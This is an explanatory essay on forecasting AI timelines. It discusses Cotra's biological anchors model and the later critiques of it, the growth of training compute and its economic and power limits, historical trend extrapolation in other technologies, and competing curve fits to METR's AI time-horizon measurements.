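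| Ten times more computation required | 2048 |
| Ten times less computation required | 2041 |
| Hardware prices halve every 4.1 years | 2049 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 2051 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year | 2039 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2032 |

The slower rates for hardware and spending come from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's full model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected slower growth in spending and a slower fall in hardware prices. The tournament's median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that a run had already cost more than that in 2023.

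### Does the brain figure matter at all?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and AI systems use resources differently, so the number of watts or operations a brain uses does not show how many an AI system needs.

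*Bio Anchors*, a set of extracts from Scott Alexander's 2022 discussion of the dispute, records a second argument from Yudkowsky. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers should be able to reproduce the AI of 2021 with the older methods and 50 times the computing power, which he thought absurd. He expected progress to come from new ideas that make a long-standing task possible for the first time, and a smooth efficiency curve can't represent such ideas.

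Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report does not make. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. If an expensive brute-force method would probably work by some date, a cleverer method could work sooner, so the date is a rough upper limit. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but it still requires that one of the anchors be high enough.

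A reader pointed out a more specific weakness in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how much worse AI would be than the brain, Cotra compared human inventions with natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model adds algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, so it needs an estimate of how good algorithms were in that year.

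The effect of an error in the compute requirement depends on the growth rate. In the simplified calculation above, a tenfold error moves the date by three or four years. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the same error moves it by one year, and the five orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors take only five years to cross. With fast enough growth, Yudkowsky is nearly right that the brain figure doesn't affect the date, although the date then depends heavily on the growth rate.

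### The parameter that was wrong

In August 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events. She had also raised her estimate of how many operations a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times more powerful than her reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. But she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which favored a later date.

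Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but Epoch's figures give 200%, a tripling each year. He says she expected effective compute, the product of physical computation and algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. But her own assumptions multiply to only about 2.5, so her underestimate was larger than he says. The 3.6 appears to be Epoch's figure for physical computation alone.

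Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because a narrow test is easier to optimize for than transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between her rate and Epoch's. Most of the rest arises because the study's own rate was lower than Epoch's. Alexander attributes this to the test being easy and researchers having already found the obvious improvements.

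Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely.

| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Linear programming software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption, depending on the anchor | 24 to 42 months | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Superforecasters, image classification, 2024–2030 | 19 months | 1.5-fold |
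| Epoch, image classification, 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch, used in Alexander's retrospective | about 8 months | 3-fold |

Researchers can't measure this kind of progress directly, so they compare models of different sizes and dates, work out how much of the improvement computation and data explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. In 2024 Epoch's researchers estimated a halving time of eight months for language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the simplified calculation, varying only the halving time across that interval moves the medium-horizon crossing from 2029 to 2038.

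Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, and the crossing in 2032 is consistent with this. He also cites John Crox, who put Epoch's growth rates into a 2023 model by Davidson that built on Cotra's and got AGI in 2030. The growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The remaining years came from a second input Crox changed, based on his judgement that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development.

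Alexander's retrospective can show that one of Cotra's inputs was wrong, because growth rates from 2020 to 2025 are now on record. He cannot yet check her date against the outcome, so he can only compare it with other people's forecasts, which he calls "the current vibes". If AGI arrives in 2050, her original median will have been excellent despite the error in her algorithmic progress figure.

Some critics had noticed the weak point early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* observed that she had spent most of her time on the computation requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two guessed values, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used single values for growth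 rates where she should have used probability distributions. A wide distribution for algorithmic progress would probably have raised the model's probability for dates around 2030 above roughly 8%.

Alexander thinks the paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted has not happened, since developers have improved AI mainly by scaling up deep learning. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a faster method first. He therefore expected an earlier date either way, and most forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier too.

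### How long training compute can keep growing

Physical training compute is easier to measure than algorithmic progress, but people have already misjudged its trend once. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Epoch AI later found evidence that this trend was already breaking down at the time, and newer data gave a doubling time of about six months. Extrapolated from AlphaStar's 10^23 operations in 2019, the faster trend gives about 10^29 operations by 2025, and the slower one gives 4 × 10^26.

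The slower trend was almost exactly right. Epoch's largest estimate for a 2025 model is about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, so the largest known training run grew roughly 4.4-fold a year. This fits Epoch's long-run estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth.

On the same trend, the largest training run of mid-2026 would use around 2 × 10^27 operations, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading companies have released none for their closed 2026 models. Estimates based on the number of chips and the length of a run can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which now accounts for much of recent systems' capability.

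Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats computation as the main driver of AI progress and extrapolates it together with the investment, data and electricity it requires. Money may be the first of these to run short. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, and spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a single run would cost $300 billion, about 1% of US output, around 2032. Developers also pay for computation to run experiments and serve customers. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, and at the same growth rate, that total would reach 1% of US output in 2028.

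The supply of electricity and chips also limits growth in training compute. Suppose a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then need about 145,000 chips for 100 days and 200 megawatts of power. After four more years of fourfold annual growth, a 100-day run would need 37 million such chips and over 50 gigawatts, around a tenth of average US electricity use. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs could cut the power needed by a factor of ten or more, but supplying several gigawatts for one run would still require new power stations and transmission lines. Epoch AI adds that companies would have a strong incentive to overcome these bottlenecks if AI were capable enough to justify the spending.

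If spending stops growing, physical computation will increase only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.3-fold a year on Cotra's assumption instead of more than fourfold. Algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers test new ideas by running large experiments. At recent rates, effective compute grows tenfold in about a year. The same growth would take about 20 months with flat spending, and over four years if algorithmic progress also fell to the rate Cotra assumed.

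## How well trends in other technologies have held

Forecasts of training compute assume that growth rates measured over a few years will last for a decade or more. Many older technologies have long cost records, so researchers can test this kind of assumption by making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

### Forecasting 53 technologies from every past year

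In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies in chemistry, energy, computer hardware, genomics, consumer goods and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they estimated the trend from six years of data and forecast the cost in every later year on record. Then they moved the starting date forward a year and repeated the process. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead to compare with actual costs.

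Their model is a noisy version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage on average:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + average yearly change + random shock.

As in Roodman's model of economic growth, shocks have lasting effects. A shortage that raises the cost by 20% also raises all later costs by 20%, so errors accumulate. On the log scale, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly

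K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ comes from the shocks themselves. The τ²/m arises because the estimated trend is slightly wrong, and each further year adds the same mistake again. With five yearly changes, the bracket is 1.2 one year ahead and 100 twenty years ahead, so the typical error, which is the square root, grows about ninefold. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket at twenty years is only 32.

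Actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because one year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a constant, fitted to the observed errors, to allow for this.

They applied the method to the price of solar modules (the panels themselves, excluding installation). A module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a typical yearly shock of 15%. Their full formula gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt.

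| Year | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02–1.18 |

The median for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30 a watt. Even after 33 years of falling prices, the range for 2023 includes prices well above the 2013 price. Actual module prices fell during 2023 from roughly 23 cents a watt to 13, or from about 18 cents to 10 in 2013 dollars. Those prices are well below the median but inside the range.

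Unlike the 1960 population forecasters, Farmer and Lafond checked their error ranges against thousands of forecasts, some of which ran across sharp breaks in a trend. Such a test is a much better reason to trust an error range than a close fit to old data. But their selection of technologies probably makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, because they used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen.

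They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, while that of American milk fell by about 2%, but the yearly departures from the average were dozens of times larger for sequencing. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress is a reason to put wide error bands on forecasts.

### Calendar time or total production

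*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already compared six simple formulas on 62 technologies, also by forecasting from past dates. In Moore's law, cost depends on the date. In Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A third formula uses only the current year's production, and the other three are variations or combinations of these.

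Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its extra constant let it fit the noise as well as the trend. It forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost also falls by 20% every three years, so elapsed time predicts the cost as well as total production does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster who gets the same date from both laws therefore has little more evidence than one who used either alone.

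The laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If production in this example began to double only every six years, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost every six years, while Moore's law would still predict a 20% fall every three years. AI developers may face such a change within a decade, because spending on training runs can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Extrapolating AI capability by date assumes that inputs such as spending will keep growing as they have. Extrapolating by training compute avoids this assumption but requires a separate forecast of compute. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of changing production growth to test which law predicts costs better in such cases.

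### Jumps above the trend

Average errors can hide rare, very large surprises. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since it took five years, it counts as a 95-year jump.

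The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress, including 39 of more than a hundred years' worth. Many of these came from sparse or erratic data. Counting only jumps clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend left 14 that exceeded a hundred years' worth of progress. These 14 jumps occurred in 12 of the trends and were caused by ten events.

| Event | Record it broke | Jump, in years |
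|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
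| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. One determined engineer can break a size record without building anything very useful. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The two AI trends, in chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of more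 than ten years, although the image data went back only two years.

Across the trends, the average chance of a large, clear jump was about 0.1% a year, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. The chance of a jump during a ten-year forecast is therefore roughly 1%, but if a technology eventually reaches some distant level, the chance that it does so during a jump is about one in seven. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so its rates are probably too high for technology in general. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, suggests that about 4 technologies in 50 would show a large, clear jump.

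Extending a trend can't reveal a jump that breaks it, but other evidence sometimes can. Before 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplane speeds were rising much faster than ship speeds, but no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so this progress didn't affect the record crossing speed. Once aeroplanes had enough range, a single flight raised the record about fourfold. A forecaster who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have anticipated the jump. Nuclear weapons were harder to anticipate because chemical explosives had improved only about fourfold in a thousand years, and the evidence that a jump was possible lay in the physics of fission.

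An intelligence explosion could depend on a similar threshold. If AI speeds up research only modestly until it can do every step, forecasters could not predict the later acceleration from a chart of AI's past effect on research. They would do better to track the steps that AI still can't do.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress may be a closer analogy for an intelligence explosion than single jumps. Grace counted such changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. She checked this only quickly, but the pattern suggests that after a jump, forecasters should consider a new rate of growth instead of assuming that the old one will resume.

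The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for comparison. The growth of Royal Navy ships had roughly followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of that hyperbola. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

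### A speed record that stopped and a solar boom that didn't

The airspeed record rose for more than seventy years. Propeller aircraft set the early records, and jets took over once propellers neared their limits. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, flew at 1,132 mph, 310 mph above the previous record, according to Flight's *Speed Record* (1956). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* counts this as 19 years of progress in one jump, because the record had been rising by about 16 mph a year. Afterwards it rose by about 129 mph a year.

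Extrapolating from 1956, the speed record would have reached about 1,450 mph by 1976 at the slower rate and about 3,700 mph at the faster one. In July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it since. The record had been rising for 73 years by then, so under Lindy's law it had an even chance of continuing to rise until at least 2049.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, attributes the stop to the limits of the last type of engine and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop a better one. The second reason seems more important. People already knew how to fly faster, since the rocket-powered X-15 had reached about 4,500 mph in 1967 (rocket planes don't count towards this record), but few customers needed to. Satellites took over much of the spying. Supersonic airliners burned a lot of fuel, and their sonic booms led the United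 States to ban supersonic passenger flights over land in 1973. A forecaster in 1970 would have learned more by studying what buyers wanted than by studying the speed chart.

With solar power, official forecasters made the opposite mistake. Alexander reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. The agency repeatedly expected yearly installations to level off or even fall, but they kept growing. It describes these projections as scenarios based on particular policies, not forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of any one edition, but not of making the same error for years. Alexander gives a similar example from the United Nations, whose demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off sooner than they did.

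But extending solar's growth trend didn't work either. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that if the trend continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the agency had solar at 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so 20% of all energy by 2027 is far out of reach. The agency's figure looks much too low, since solar's share of electricity had doubled in three years and would pass 16% before 2030 at that pace. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and they gave no error band for this extrapolation.

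### AI as a sum of sigmoids

If each type of engine follows its own sigmoid, the overall record is roughly a sum of sigmoids. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They fitted three overlapping sigmoids, one for each wave of AI development, to their main data, a running count of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In the table, a wave's midpoint is its inflection point.

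| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling (systems) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | mid-2024 | 1,665 |

They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore considered the singularity unlikely to come soon. The third curve reaches about 97% of its ceiling in 2040. A single sigmoid fitted to the number of AI papers gave a midpoint in late 2024 and an end around 2036.

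The data leave the ceiling very uncertain. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them. For 2023, the sum of these curves is within about 1% of the overall curve, but their ceilings add up to about 1,250 systems, compared with about 1,740 for the overall curve. The data stop just before the overall curve's midpoint, which is too early for even a close fit to determine the ceiling well.

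The log-periodic formula that Johansen and Sornette had used for population fitted the overall count almost as well as the sum of sigmoids, with an R² of 0.9995 against 0.9996, even though it has a critical date instead of a ceiling. The plain exponential did clearly worse, at 0.945. The data are therefore some evidence against constant exponential growth in the number of systems, but they don't show that growth will level off.

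Even a correct forecast of the count wouldn't date the singularity. A minor chatbot and a system that can automate research each add one to the count, so capability could rise quickly while the count flattened. The forecast also assumes that no breakthrough starts a fourth wave. Jin and colleagues expect such a breakthrough before the third wave ends, because one came before each of the previous two ended, but their model can't predict when.

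### Units that keep their meaning

The cost and speed records are useful because their units hardly change. A kilowatt-hour does the same work now as it did in 1956, and a mile per hour is the same for a biplane and a jet. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit of output kept the same function throughout the record. Farmer and Lafond call finding such units a constant problem in technology forecasting. A modern television, for example, is so much better than an early one that their prices are hard to compare. Farmer and Lafond kept televisions in the data anyway, and their error bands were still accurate, so the units don't need to be perfect.

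When two technologies are measured in the same unit, a forecaster can also estimate when one will overtake the other. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar whose price per watt was a third of solar's in 2013 and wasn't falling. If solar's price fell 10% a year, it would take about 11 years to match the rival's, which gives solar an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. Transformative AI has no comparable threshold, because nobody knows what test score or amount of training compute corresponds to it.

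## One series of AI measurements, three different curves

Scores on AI tests are poorly suited to extrapolation because they can't exceed 100% and each test has its own scale. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a unit that should stay meaningful for longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and the end of 2025, the longest horizon rose from about two seconds to about five hours.

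People have fitted an exponential, a sigmoid and a hyperbola to this series. The exponential keeps doubling, the sigmoid levels off at a little over three hours, and one version of the hyperbola reached infinity in November 2025.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

No single test suited both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and the models of 2025, which wrote complex programs. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks and graded them by how long they take people. One set has 66 small steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds each. Another has machine learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours, and the third covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The original 2025 study, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues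 at METR, used 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times the tasks. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. Failed attempts don't count, so a task that most people fail gets the time of the few who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. Participants had to stop after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, so the times for the longest tasks depend most on such estimates.

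Each model then attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program scores the results. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.5, the formula gives these chances.

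| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The same curve gives this model an 80% horizon of only 35 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's values as of October 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes.

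A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours solves some four-hour tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, rather than succeeding on half its attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if all attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

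### The year in which the line starts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave different doubling times for different stretches of the data. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A task that takes a person a working month (167 hours) is about 31 times longer, or just under five doublings.

| First year of data | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167-hour task reached |
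|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 17 months apart, although all three lines use the same measurements. Which line to use depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it won't. It attributes the recent pace, which it estimates at tenfold a year, to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but not once it became a large part. The paper therefore forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Anyone who knows the budgets can check this reasoning, which makes it more useful than a bare claim that growth will slow.

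The measurements also change. When METR moved to the larger set of tasks, its values for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lower values for early models and higher values for recent ones made the trend line steeper, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That change alone moves the projected date for the 167-hour task more than five months earlier.

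In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, lowering recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's fell from 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) to about 4.9 hours. If the doubling times stay the same, this change delays the dates in the table by only 11 to 24 days.

### A sigmoid with a ceiling of about 200 minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau at least as well as continued doubling. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's values for 15 frontier models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

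They plotted the ceiling without giving its value, but it should be twice the horizon at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's 50% horizon on the old set of tasks as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the horizon at the inflection point in early June was between these values, the ceiling is between about 180 and 220 minutes.

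Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. Anthropic released it in the same month as GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and METR measured it at about 4.8 hours on the old tasks. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling. Some of this difference comes from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about five hours, at the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6.

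Astral Codex Ten puts the paper's curve first in a list of sigmoids that people announced too early. The curve belongs there, but its inclusion is a little unfair to the authors, who said they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

Their second model gives a reason for a plateau. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason step by step, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. The basic part had its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its own in June 2026. In this model, reasoning kept overall ability growing after the basic part had begun to flatten, and only another breakthrough of the same size could prevent a plateau.

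Ge and colleagues also proved a result about multiplying several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of the product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. If three parts start out growing at the same rate, the product first grows at three times that rate. Its growth slows to about twice that rate after the first part flattens, to about the same rate after the second, and to almost nothing after the third. Percentage growth in this simplified version only slows, whereas in METR's data it sped up after 2024. The version Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up because it adds the reasoning part only for models trained to reason.

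That version's projection almost matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. In February, nobody could have used new measurements to choose between them.

### Hyperbolas that ended in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted hyperbolas to the same series, using the formula

h = A/(T − t)^q,

where T is the blow-up date, A is a constant and q controls the shape. Each value of q gave a different date.

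| q | Blow-up date | Time from a month-long horizon to the blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The contributor preferred values up to 3, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually small. He also expected a model that could do month-long tasks to be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. The date for q = 3 is two days after the date von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated for world population. All three preferred dates have passed, and models still fail at many tasks.

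The fit kept improving as q increased, all the way to 40, so the best-fitting hyperbola was the one closest to an exponential. This was already a warning sign. A hyperbola's growth rate is q/(T − t), so a curve with a larger q needs a later blow-up date, T, to match the growth in the data, and its growth rate then changes less over the period of the data. At the growth rate of an exponential fitted to the same data, a hyperbola with q = 40 would blow up in about two decades.

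Other readers drew the opposite conclusion from the newest data. One of them, tdko, thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast published that April.

### Errors in minutes and errors in percentages

The hyperbolas and the sigmoid both seemed to fit much better than the exponential, but both comparisons had the same flaw. The new curves were fitted to the horizons themselves, in units of time, while the exponential was fitted to their logarithms.

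A curve fitted in minutes follows the last few models closely because their errors count most. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% is an error of 27 minutes, while missing a four-minute horizon by 20% is an error of 48 seconds. After squaring, the first error counts more than a thousand times as much as the second. On a logarithmic scale they count equally, so a curve fitted to logarithms must also match the early models. Scoring both curves by their errors in minutes therefore gives the first a large advantage.

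Another LessWrong contributor noticed this in the code for the hyperbolas and refitted the curves. The hyperbola here has q = 2 when fitted on the ordinary scale.

| Curve | Scale used for fitting | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Logarithmic | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola | Ordinary | 0.21 |
| Exponential | Ordinary | 0.11 |
| Hyperbola | Logarithmic | 6.9 |

The original comparison used the first two rows, where the hyperbola fits much better. When both curves are fitted the same way, the exponential fits better on either scale. The first contributor accepted the correction and added it to his post.

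Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures appear to be in squared minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the fits minimize different errors and are therefore "not directly comparable". The sigmoid also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two.

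The early models had little influence on their fit, as a similar curve shows. A sigmoid with the same inflection point, a ceiling of 200 minutes and an early doubling time of 80 days comes within 15 minutes of METR's values for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. For GPT-2, it gives a horizon of about 25 millionths of a second instead of two seconds. That error is negligible when measured in minutes, but the estimate is too low by a factor of about 80,000.

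The logarithmic scale seems the better choice because the uncertainty in METR's measurements is roughly proportional to their size. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, about half to twice the estimate. But a fair comparison still doesn't show which curve is right. The contributor who corrected the hyperbolas also tried a double exponential, which was almost indistinguishable from the exponential over the existing data but rose much faster afterwards. A sigmoid had an even smaller error in ordinary units, partly because it has an extra constant, and predicted much slower growth.

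### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing it with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 models in their data and fitted to the results.

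The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumed. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase.

To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the curves and the straight line almost coincide.

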